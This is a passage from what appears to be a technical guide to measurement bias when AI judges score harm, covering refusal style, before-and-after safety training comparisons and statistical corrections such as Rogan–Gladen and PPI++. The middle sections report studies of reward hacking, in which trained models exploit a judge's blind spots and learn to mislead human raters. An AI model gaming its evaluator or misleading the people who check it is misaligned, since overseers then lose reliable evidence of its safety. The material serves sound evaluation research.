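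An evaluator could fit a similar regression to harm labels, but the assumption that length is irrelevant is much less safe there. Suppose model A complies with 10% of harmful requests and model B with 2%. Both refuse in about 30 words and comply in about 400, and the judge makes no mistakes. Comparing the models at equal length would then erase the true fivefold difference, because every 30-word reply is a refusal and every 400-word reply is harmful, whichever model wrote it.

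An evaluator cannot tell from the regression whether judges flag long replies because of their length or because long replies contain more harm. To isolate judge error, the evaluator must compare outputs that share a reference label. If the judge flags 2% of long harmless replies and 0.2% of short harmless replies, the extra flags are errors, and correcting for them is legitimate. This comparison is still risky for severity scores on harmful outputs, since longer instructions may be more useful to an attacker and so deserve a higher score.

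### Measuring a feature's effect by rewriting

A simple comparison of long and short outputs, or of apologetic and blunt ones, confuses the feature with everything that accompanies it. Rewriting avoids this by changing the feature and keeping the content fixed:

1. Take a sample of outputs from both models, with expert labels on as many as the budget allows.
2. Make two versions of each output, one with the feature and one without.
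3. Have people who have not seen the original labels check a sample of the new versions, and discard rewrites that changed the label.
4. Have the judge label each version in a separate conversation, and compare its verdicts separately for harmful and harmless outputs.
5. Count how often each model shows the feature in its original outputs, and multiply the difference by the effect found in step 4.

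In the opening example, an evaluator might prepare 2,000 refusals in two versions, one with a description of the danger and one without. If the judge flags 60 of the refusals with the description and 4 of those without it, the description raises the false-positive rate by 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.0 to 3.6. Multiplying by the 50-point difference in how often the models describe the danger gives a gap in false-positive rates of 1.4 points, with an interval of about 1.0 to 1.8. The human check has to confirm that the added descriptions contain no usable harmful information.

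This experiment needs fewer expert labels than most. If a rewrite cannot have changed the true label but the judge's verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, and the evaluator can see this without knowing which. When harm is rare, the change in the overall flag rate is close to the change in the false-positive rate. Measuring the effect on sensitivity still requires outputs that experts have labelled harmful.

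Some judges also give different verdicts on the same input. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the same comparisons twice with the judges' randomness setting at zero, and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts. The evaluator should therefore also judge some outputs twice without rewriting them, and attribute to the feature only the verdict changes that exceed the rate found in those repeats.

Using a language model to rewrite replies can introduce another bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used Command R to lengthen replies, and warn that Command R and Command R Plus, when acting as judges, may have favoured the lengthened replies because the wording was familiar. Adding a fixed sentence, such as their apology, avoids that problem but may look unnatural in front of a detailed answer. If only a language model can make the change, the evaluator can have the same model paraphrase other outputs without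 adding the feature, to measure how much the paraphrasing alone affects the judge.

Testing one feature at a time can also miss effects that arise only when features combine, as in a long, apologetic story. To measure the whole effect of style, the evaluator can rewrite model A's outputs in B's style and see how much A's observed harm rate changes. The human check matters most here, because a model doing the rewriting may tone down harmful text, and the judge would then be right to flag it less often.

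## Comparing a model before and after safety training

Developers check whether safety training worked by running the same benchmark on a model before and after it. The judge may err at different rates on the two versions, as it may on any two models, because safety training aims to change what the model writes and the judge bases its decisions only on that text. This can happen even though the versions share an architecture, most of their training data and the benchmark's prompts. Fiedler warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a judge's measured error rates may not hold equally well for both.

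Developers publish before-and-after comparisons in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, with the version that replaced it on 3 October. Language models grade the replies, and the main score is the share they judge not to break OpenAI's policies. If that share rises, the model may have improved, or the graders may have made different mistakes on the new replies.

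### How a judge can invent, inflate or hide a gain

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are harmful before training, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The observed harm rate is then 10.8%. The table shows the observed harm rate on the same benchmark after training in four situations.

| After training | True harm rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed rate | Reported fall | True fall |
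|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less harm, same judge errors | 6% | 0.90 | 2% | 7.3% | 33% | 40% |
| Same harm, more of it missed | 10% | 0.60 | 2% | 7.8% | 28% | 0% |
| Less harm, more of it missed | 6% | 0.60 | 2% | 5.5% | 49% | 40% |
| Less harm, more false alarms | 6% | 0.90 | 5% | 10.1% | 6% | 40% |

If the judge errs at the same rates on both models, it understates the gain from safety training. If it misses more of the harm in the trained model's responses, the measured gain can be 28% when the model is no safer, or 49% when the true gain is 40%. If its false-positive rate is instead three percentage points higher on the trained model, the measured gain is close to zero even when the true gain is 40%, and the developer might abandon training that worked.

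A significance test does not help to tell these cases apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, another system card, uses an exact McNemar test, which checks whether chance could explain the balance of verdict changes between versions. It marks the changes in the scores for gore and sexual content as significant. Suppose the test were applied to 1,000 prompts in the second row. If the judge misses 30 harmful outputs that it would have caught before, and its 18 false alarms fall on different prompts each time, about 48 prompts lose a flag and 18 gain one. The test would then report a significant improvement, with a p-value of about 0.0003, even though the model had not improved.

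The judge's error rates can change between the two measurements if the remaining harm is subtler, if training rewarded outputs that the judge wrongly passes, if refusals are worded differently, or if someone updated the judge.

### Harm that is harder to recognise

The judge from the discussion of spectrum effects catches 95% of blatant harms and 50% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 0.90 if eight in nine harmful outputs are blatant, and 0.60 if two in nine are. Trainers probably find and label blatant failures more easily, so safety training is likely to shift the mix toward subtle harms even if no AI judge is used in training.

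How much this matters depends on whether the blatant harm disappears or changes form. Before training, 8.9% of outputs in the example are blatantly harmful and 1.1% are subtly harmful. If training only removed blatant harm, the judge's sensitivity would not fall to 0.60 until the true harm rate had dropped to about 1.4%, a large and real improvement. The false gain in the table's second row requires subtle harm to rise from 1.1% to 7.8% of outputs as it replaces blatant harm. This could happen if training taught the model to put the same dangerous information in more cautious language.

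*A Coin Flip for Safety* similarly raises the possibility that, when different models are compared, one appears robust because its style of reply leads judges to miss harm.

### Training that selects the judge's misses

In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. If a judge does the scoring, a harmful output that the judge misses gets the same reward as a harmless one, so training discourages only the harm that the judge catches. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

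Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises no false alarms. Training against this judge eliminates 80% of the caught harm and none of the missed harm. The measured harm rate then falls by 80%, from 9% to 1.8%, while the true rate falls by 72%, from 10% to 2.8%. The judge's sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.64. If half of the eliminated harm had instead turned into harm the judge misses, the true rate would be 6.4%, a fall of only 36%, but the measured fall would still be 80%.

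Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that over months of automated prompt optimisation, the search moved towards prompts that exploited the evaluator's errors instead of averaging those errors out.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to write answers that met lists of written criteria, and a language model judged which criteria each answer met during training. At regular intervals, three stronger models from different developers, none of them used in the training, checked the same answers. The team then calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three outside judges rejected.

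With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising after the model had stopped improving. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge lost a quarter of its gain in the later part of training.

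Wrongly crediting a criterion corresponds to missing a harm, although the share of new credits that are wrong is not a miss rate. Errors are measured against a panel of AI judges, which agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. A developer who validated the judge then would have had no warning of how its errors would grow.

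People are vulnerable to the same effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models with rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then marked answers from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. They had three minutes for a question about a long text and ten minutes for a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers written after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

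The next table covers only the questions that both versions got wrong. In its last column, wrong answers count as positives, just as harmful outputs do for a judge of harm.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Sensitivity to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 0.59 to 0.35 |
| Text questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 0.53 to 0.30 |
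| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0.70 to 0.52 |

If a harm judge raised no false alarms but its sensitivity fell from 0.59 on the model before safety training to 0.35 on the model after it, the measured harm rate would fall by 41% even if the model had not become any safer.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the markers had tried less hard on the later answers, and found that they had spent at least as much time on those as on the earlier ones. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, which fits the idea that the remaining failures were harder to recognise. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the main cause, more than training in general. The study used 2024 models and hurried readers, so the size of the effect may be different when experts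 check a current model for harm.

Choosing a judge that performs better in validation may not solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that evaluators that reason before scoring consistently beat those that don't on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a model trains against them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, describes a model trained against a grader of reasoning steps. Rephrasing the model's responses removed 43% of its gain in score, which means that much of the gain depended on wording.

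### Refusals that read differently

Safety training also changes the harmless outputs. The previous section showed that a refusal's wording and length can cause false positives, so a new refusal style can change the false-positive rate by itself.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show how a judge's validation may not hold for a new style of reply. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The safety examples contained a formal refusal and a reason in one version, and only the reason in another. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, classified each reply as a refusal or compliance, and it was right on 98.33% of 120 test replies.

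Kim and Kim then had five graduate students mark 550 replies from a model trained on reasons alone. The prompts were harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.48 between the judge and the students. It was 0.60 for WildGuard, a safety classifier, and 0.81 for the same Llama model with stricter instructions. The original judge had counted some partial refusals and deflections as compliance.

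Part of the disagreement arises because the students applied the stricter definition. The study also has no human labels for replies from the model trained on formal refusals, so it can't show that the judge erred differently on the two models. It does show that a judge's 98% accuracy on one set of replies is weak evidence of how often it agrees with people on another. If the judge made the same mistake on harmful requests, it would count hedged refusals as harmful compliance, which would raise its false-positive rate.

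The measured safety differences in that study were small enough for this to matter. On one set of harmful requests, the judge marked 6% of replies as compliant for the Llama version trained on reasons alone, compared with 2% for the version trained on refusals and reasons. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the two kinds of training were never more than 3 points apart, and neither was consistently worse. Kim and Kim also read the replies to harmful requests that the judge had marked as compliant and saw no systematic difference in how the versions failed, but this check could not find harms the judge had missed.

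Recent training can change refusals much more. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a move from hard refusals to "safe-completions", in which the model helps as far as policy allows. Suppose a judge flags 1% of plain refusals and 9% of harmless partial answers. If partial answers grow from an eighth of harmless outputs to half, the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 5%, the same change that nearly hid the gain in the first table.

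The bias can also favour the developer. If training made a wordy model refuse in one sentence, the judge's false-positive rate might fall from 5% to 2%. The observed harm rate would then fall from 10.1% to 7.3%, even if the true rate stayed at 6%.

### Updates to the judge

Months may pass between the two measurements, and the judge may change in that time. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) notes that providers may retire or update models without notice, which can make it impossible to reproduce an earlier evaluation. If an update lowered the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 and its false-positive rate from 2% to 1%, a model's measured harm rate would fall from 10.8% to 8.9% even if its true rate stayed at 10%.

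Newer judges are not necessarily more accurate, or even predictably stricter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared neighbouring versions in two series of judges and found only one robust gain in accuracy, when Qwen3 grew from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. It found no such gain between successive releases of the MiniMax judges.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the belief that newer judges are stricter by having older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by about the same amount on a small set that included constructed cases, but by only 0.11 on the larger pool, a difference that could be due to chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its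 written comments differed between proposals. Its scores still distinguished between items on code reviews, so a judge that passes a check on one task may fail on another.

Zhang and Yang say evaluators can recalibrate if a new judge shifts all scores together, should rescore the old items with the new judge if their order changes, and should not use the new judge if its scores bunch together. They propose making about 200 calls to the judge to check which has happened before relying on it. Their evidence concerns the quality of proposals, not harm, and they set the thresholds for this check after seeing part of the data. They also found that a single conversion from old scores to new ones corrected the average but removed under 8% of the item-by-item differences, which is a reason to rejudge old outputs instead of only adjusting the old harm rate.

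### What each safeguard can fix

Developers can rejudge the old version's outputs, bring in a judge that had no part in training, or have experts label outputs from both versions without knowing which version produced them. These measures address different sources of unequal error.

| Source of unequal error | Rejudge old outputs with the same judge version | Use a judge not involved in training | Blind expert labels on both versions |
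|---|---|---|---|
| Subtler harm | No | Only if the new judge recognises it better | Yes, if the experts recognise it |
| Changed refusals | No | Only if the new judge ignores the change | Yes |
| Selected misses | No | Partly | Yes, if the experts do not share the misses |
| Updated judge | Yes | No | Yes, if experts label both versions together |

In the example of the updated judge, rejudging the old outputs with the new judge would give 8.9% for both versions, and the false gain would disappear. The evaluator needs to have kept the old outputs and should use the same instructions and cutoff for both sets. Judging both versions with a saved copy of an open-weight judge also works, since nobody can update it remotely. With either method, the judge may still err at different rates on the two versions because their outputs differ. A newer judge may even favour the newer model if the developer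 built both from the same base.

Stored outputs can also bias the comparison if the developer used them to choose the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* system card describes a test set built around cases where existing models did not yet give ideal responses, and warns that error rates on it are not representative. Suppose a developer collects prompts on which the old version failed, and the old version fails on each of them half the time. The stored outputs are all failures, but an identical new version would fail only about half the time, so the failure rate would seem to have halved. Generating fresh outputs from both versions avoids this, though some bias may remain because the prompts were chosen for being hard for the old version.

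A fixed set of labelled outputs can also reveal a change in the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge repeatedly rescore items with human labels and tracks the gap between its scores and the labels. The items never change, so only a change in the judge can change the gap. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs. A common alternative, repeating a significance test as each new result arrives, raised false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. But a steady gap on old items does not show that the judge is equally accurate on the retrained model's outputs, which are not in the set.

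**An outside judge** helps more when it shares fewer misses with the training judge. In the earlier example where harm changed form, the true fall was 36%, but the training judge measured 80%. An outside judge that caught 90% of every kind of harm would measure 36%. One that caught only half of the harm the training judge misses, and enough of the rest to have an overall sensitivity of 0.90 before training, would measure 56%.

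Different judges often miss the same cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models graded 84 cases that a cheaper grading model had got confidently wrong. They repeated its wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if their errors were unrelated. The study picked the cheaper model's most confident errors, so the overlap on ordinary errors is smaller. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise found that their weak and strong training judges made each type of error in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one failed about seven times as often.

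Two judges given the same written criteria also share any gaps in those criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even after training with the stronger judge, judges given the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Running both judges on both versions is still useful. If the harm rate falls much more by the training judge's count than by the outside judge's, a likely cause is that training favoured harmful responses the training judge misses. Researchers make the same comparison with reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that measured over-optimisation as the gap between the score from the reward model used in training and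 the score from one kept out of it. If the two judges agree, the fall may still be overstated, because they may miss the same harmful responses. The outside judge must also have had no indirect role in producing the trained version. A developer who picks the best of ten trained versions by a judge's score has selected for that judge's misses too, even if no version was trained against it.

**Blind labels.** Of these measures, only reference labels on both versions can expose all four sources of unequal error. Crayton's study of follow-up prompts shows how much such labels can change a result. According to an automatic scorer with an overall F1 of 0.916 (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity), one prompt raised the rate of invented claims by 9.3 points. A separate rater labelled replies to both prompts for the same 300 combinations of model and question, without seeing the scorer's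 verdicts or the hypotheses, and found a difference of 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. That rater was also a language model, so the true difference remains uncertain.

To compare two versions of a model, the evaluator would draw outputs from both for the same prompts, remove anything that identifies the version, and shuffle them into one batch for experts to label. Labelling the outputs together also keeps the experts' standards from drifting between the two measurements. The sample has to include outputs that the judge did not flag.

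Hiding the model version from experts prevents their expectations from influencing the labels, but it does not make well-disguised harm easier to see. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people did not know which version they were reading and still approved far more wrong answers after training. The reference labels used to identify their mistakes came from people without time limits and from full sets of program tests. Experts who check a retrained model for subtle harm need similar time and tools.

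## Correcting the comparison with labelled outputs

Expert labels on a sample of outputs show where the judge went wrong and let an evaluator estimate the harm rates an error-free judge would have reported. Correcting each model's harm rate with labels on its own outputs can remove the bias that comes from unequal error, but using one model's labels to correct both leaves that bias in place and usually enlarges it.

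### Solving for the true rate

The observed rate of any model is p = F + a·J. Solving for the true rate gives

a = (p − F) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Subtracting F removes the rate that false positives would produce even if no outputs were harmful, and dividing by J undoes the shrinkage.

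Take the judge that reported 4.56% for model A and 5.72% for model B when the true rates were 4% and 2%. Its sensitivity was 0.90 on both, but its false-positive rate was 1% on A and 4% on B. With each model's own error rates, the correction gives

a_A = (4.56% − 1%) / 0.89 = 4%

a_B = (5.72% − 4%) / 0.86 = 2%

Labelling outputs from two models costs twice as much as labelling outputs from one, so evaluators are tempted to estimate the judge's error rates on one model and use them for both. The table shows the result of doing this.

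| Error rates used in the correction | Corrected rate for A | Corrected rate for B | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own | 4.0% | 2.0% | +2.0 points |
| A's rates for both | 4.0% | 5.3% | −1.3 points |
| The average of the two for both | 2.4% | 3.7% | −1.3 points |
| B's rates for both | 0.7% | 2.0% | −1.3 points |

Every shared correction leaves B looking more harmful, because subtracting the same F from both rates and dividing both by the same positive J cannot change their order. F cancels when we take the difference between the corrected rates, so the corrected gap is the observed gap divided by J. Here, a gap of −1.16 points in the wrong direction widens to −1.3. A shared correction can therefore improve the estimated size of a gap, but it adds no evidence about which model is safer.

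### The bias from borrowed error rates

Fiedler derives the bias that arises when an evaluator corrects one model with error rates measured on another. Restated for harm, with A's rates applied to B, it is

bias in B's corrected rate = [a_B·(Se_B − Se_A) + (1 − a_B)·(F_B − F_A)] / J_A

The expression in square brackets is the extra share of B's outputs that the judge flags because its error rates on B differ from those on A. Subtracting F_A does not remove these extra flags, and dividing by J_A magnifies them. In the example, the bias is 0.98 × 3 / 0.89, or 3.3 percentage points, so the estimated harm rate for B is 5.3% when the true rate is 2%.

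When harm is rare, 1 − a_B is close to 1, so each point of difference in specificity shifts the corrected rate by about a point or more. The shift is 1.1 points here, and it would be almost 2 points with a J of 0.5. A one-point difference in sensitivity shifts the corrected rate by only 0.02 points. Fiedler notes that sensitivity to correct answers matters more than specificity when measuring the accuracy of models that are right more than half of the time.

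Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, proves the same result for two versions of one AI agent. Correcting the new version with the old version's error rates removes the shrinkage but divides by J, and so enlarges, the part of the error that comes from unequal error rates. If the versions are close in quality, there is little shrinkage to remove, and the correction makes the comparison worse. For A and B, the raw gap is off by 3.16 points, and the gap corrected with A's rates is off by 3.30.

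The harm can be much greater in practice. Li took 20 pairs of versions of a coding agent, all tested on the same 250 software problems, and had three AI judges decide whether each proposed fix worked. The reference labels came from running the software's own tests. Correcting with the old version's error rates raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Unequal error may not explain all of that rise, because the correction also divides the sampling error in the estimated rates by J, which adds noise even when the judge errs equally on both versions.

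*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It corrected the judge's verdicts using the same sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) for pairs of human reviewers, pairs of AI reviewers and mixed pairs. The correction moved a raw rate of about 20% by less than a percentage point, but had the largest effect on raw rates of 5% to 8%. By the formula, 5% becomes 2.1%. If the judge's specificity on the human pairs were one percentage point higher than assumed, the corrected figure would be 3.3%, more than 50% higher. The study's main conclusions did not depend on the correction, but a claim about the ratio of two such rates could depend on it.

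### Reading a sample of each verdict

An evaluator can avoid sensitivity and specificity altogether by asking how often each verdict is right. Every output is either flagged or not, so the true harm rate is

a = p × (share of flagged outputs that are harmful) + (1 − p) × (share of unflagged outputs that are harmful)

The first share is the judge's precision. Experts can estimate both shares for a model by labelling random samples of its flagged and unflagged outputs.

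With 10,000 outputs from model B, the judge flags 572, of which 180 are harmful, and leaves 9,428 unflagged, of which 20 are harmful. The formula gives

a_B = 0.0572 × 0.3147 + 0.9428 × 0.0021 = 0.018 + 0.002 = 2%

The experts might label 200 of the flagged outputs and 800 of the unflagged ones. They would expect to find about 63 harmful outputs in the flagged sample and about 2 in the unflagged one, which gives an estimated harm rate of 2.04%. This estimate is sensitive to the small number of missed harms. It would be 1.92% if the experts found one harmful output in the unflagged sample instead of two, and 2.27% if they found four.

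Putting A's shares into B's formula gives 4.9%. The shares would not transfer even if the judge had the same error rates on both models. If it flagged 1% of harmless outputs from both, A's shares would still give 2.6% for B instead of 2%, because harm is more common in A's outputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the judge's verdicts over many outputs and then subtracts the judge's average error on a labelled sample:

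estimate = observed rate − (false alarms − missed harms) / labelled outputs

The last term is the judge's net error, estimated separately for each model. The same quantity appears in Crayton's formula for the observed difference. If experts label 1,000 random outputs from B, they should find about 39 false alarms and 2 missed harms, a net error of 3.7 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's harm rate of 5.72% for B gives a corrected rate of 2.02%.

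A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator decide how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = harm rate among the labels + λ × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on the labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 gives the harm rate from the experts' labels alone. The best λ minimises the variance. When there are far more judged outputs than labels, it equals the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. That is about 0.79 for A and 0.31 for B, so the method relies much less on the judge for B, whose flags are mostly false alarms.

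*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ and the predictive-value method are equally precise in large samples. Both methods need labelled outputs that are representative of the model being measured, but they don't require the judge to err equally on the two models. Fiedler shows that if an evaluator saves labels by using one model's labels in PPI++ for another model, the estimate is unbiased only if the judge's error rates are the same on both models and λ is 1/J. With that λ, the method becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction using error rates from the labelled model.

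### Two models, two judges and a known answer

Fiedler tested these methods on answers that Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B gave to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The true labels came from the answer key. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample and the rest as the test set.

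The next table gives the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 minus that of Qwen, in percentage points. The shared correction used labelled outputs from Qwen only, as a developer might reuse labels from an existing model for a new one. The PPI++ column shows the version that used the same number of labels as the model-specific Rogan–Gladen correction.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw verdicts | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, model-specific | PPI++ |
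|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.3 |

In all four rows, the raw verdicts and the shared correction both put Qwen ahead, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. The shared estimates are larger because the correction divides the raw difference by J. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 on Qwen's answers, so a raw difference of −12.7 becomes about −33.

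The biology judges made very different errors on the two models. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and its J on Gemma 3 was 0.09. The model-specific correction removed the confident wrong answer, but dividing by such a small J left an almost useless interval, from −64 to +53 points.

In mathematics the error rates were much closer, but the shared correction still failed. With Mistral Large as judge, it understated Gemma 3's accuracy by 7.3 points, and Fiedler calculates that 5.4 of those points came from the borrowed error rates. The models were almost equally accurate, so an error of that size was enough to make one look clearly better.

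PPI++ was the only method to get the direction of the gap right in biology, but it put the gap at about three times its true size, probably because the labelled questions happened to exaggerate it. The error rates that Fiedler reports imply that Gemma 3 answered 193 of the 239 labelled questions correctly and Qwen 163. That is a gap of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the 478 test questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was nearly uninformative about Gemma 3, so PPI++ gave its verdicts little weight and reported roughly what the labels showed. Mistral Large had also accepted slightly more of Qwen's labelled answers than of its test answers, which lowered Qwen's estimate further and brought the gap to 14.2 points.

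Fiedler calculates the true gap from the test questions alone. The gap over all 717 questions would be about 7.4 points, so some of the apparent overshoot comes from that choice. The rest is sampling error, which a larger labelled sample would reduce. PPI++ cannot be more precise than an estimate from the labels alone when the judge adds almost no information.

A comparison based on raw verdicts can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts gave accuracies of 72% for Gemma 3 and 70% for Qwen, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. Because the two errors cancelled, the raw gap of 2.5 points was almost equal to the true gap of 2.6. The shared correction gave a gap of 12.6 points, the model-specific Rogan–Gladen correction gave −13.0, and PPI++ gave 1.1. An evaluator who saw only the raw gap could not tell that both accuracy estimates were more than twice the true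 values.

### How precise each method is

The table compares the methods on models A and B, assuming that experts label 1,000 random outputs from each and that the judge labels so many more that chance variation in its verdicts is negligible. The intervals are what an evaluator would get if the estimates exactly equalled the true rates of 4% for A and 2% for B. They use normal approximations, which are rough here because the expert-labelled sample from B would contain only about 20 harmful outputs.

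| Method | Standard error, A | Standard error, B | 95% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 0.62 points | 0.44 points | 0.5 to 3.5 points | 1.2 to 3.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, model-specific | 0.41 points | 0.73 points | 0.4 to 3.6 points | 1.1 to 7.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.37 points | 0.63 points | 0.6 to 3.4 points | 1.2 to 5.3 |
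| PPI++ or predictive values | 0.34 points | 0.38 points | 1.0 to 3.0 points | 1.4 to 3.3 |

For model B, the Rogan–Gladen correction and ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI) are less precise than using the labels alone, because they rely fully on verdicts that are mostly false alarms. PPI++ is more precise than the labels alone on both models, but the gain is much smaller on B. With PPI++, 1,000 labels give about the same precision as 3,300 labels alone on A and 1,370 on B.

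The judge's value depends on the squared correlation between its verdicts and the labels, which is 0.70 for A and 0.27 for B. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worthwhile when this figure is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not report corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 labels. Evaluators of rare harms need far more labels than that, since 15 random outputs from a model with a 2% harm rate would contain no harmful output about 74% of the time.

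Lee and colleagues work out when a Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than using the same labels to estimate the rate directly. If half of the outputs are positive and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to be better. By the same formula, both must exceed about 98% when the harm rate is 2%.

Simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* show the same ordering for more common outcomes, with true rates from 10% to 90%. PPI++ produced intervals 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were only 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The paper also proves that, with randomly chosen labels and large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction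 unless the judge is perfect.

Its test on real data was less encouraging. Two GPT judges predicted people's preferences between answers from Claude Opus 4 and answers from three rival models. With 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons labelled, PPI++ gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 points wide on average. By the usual approximation, the 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals at most about 26 points wide. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so the correction made the estimates valid but no more precise than the labels alone would have.

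A judge may save even fewer labels when comparing two models than when estimating one model's harm rate. Two versions of a model tend to fail on the same prompts, and labelling both on the same prompts already cancels much of that shared variation. Li shows that, under equal error and equal variances, the judge's efficiency gain for a comparison is its gain for a single rate multiplied by (1 − r) / (1 − r_e). Here r is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes on a prompt, and r_e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If r is 0.5 and the judge's errors are uncorrelated, a 37% gain for a single rate becomes a gain of only about 18% for the comparison. In Li's coding data, adding the judge to labels on 80 tasks narrowed the interval by 5%.

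### When the labelled outputs are not typical

Unlike the more precise methods, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if harm is more common among the labelled outputs than in the benchmark, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues varied the share of positives in the labelled set between 25% and 75% while holding the test set at 50%, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

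The choice of correction matters when evaluators reuse an archive of labelled outputs, since such archives often contain a lot of harm. Suppose that half of the labelled outputs from model B are harmful. The judge would wrongly flag 2% of them and miss harm in 5%, so it would understate their harm rate by 3 points. Prediction-powered inference would then raise B's observed rate from 5.72% to 8.7%, and the predictive-value method would give 14.4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 2%.

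*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same trade-off with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The bias of the Rogan–Gladen correction averaged less than 0.7 points as the labelled mix shifted. The paper's own method, which learns to predict the expert label from the judge's score, was biased by up to 14 points in either direction, but it needed fewer labels when the labelled mix matched that of the outputs being evaluated.

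Equal sensitivity across the two sets is itself a strong assumption. If the archive contains blatant harms and the benchmark produces subtle ones, the spectrum effect will make the judge look more sensitive than it is on the benchmark, and the Rogan–Gladen correction will fail too. Labelling a random sample of each model's current outputs avoids both problems.

### When shared error rates are defensible

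Sharing error estimates between two models requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both; equal J is not enough. Even between successive versions of one coding agent, where sharing might seem safest, Li detected unequal error in 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair.

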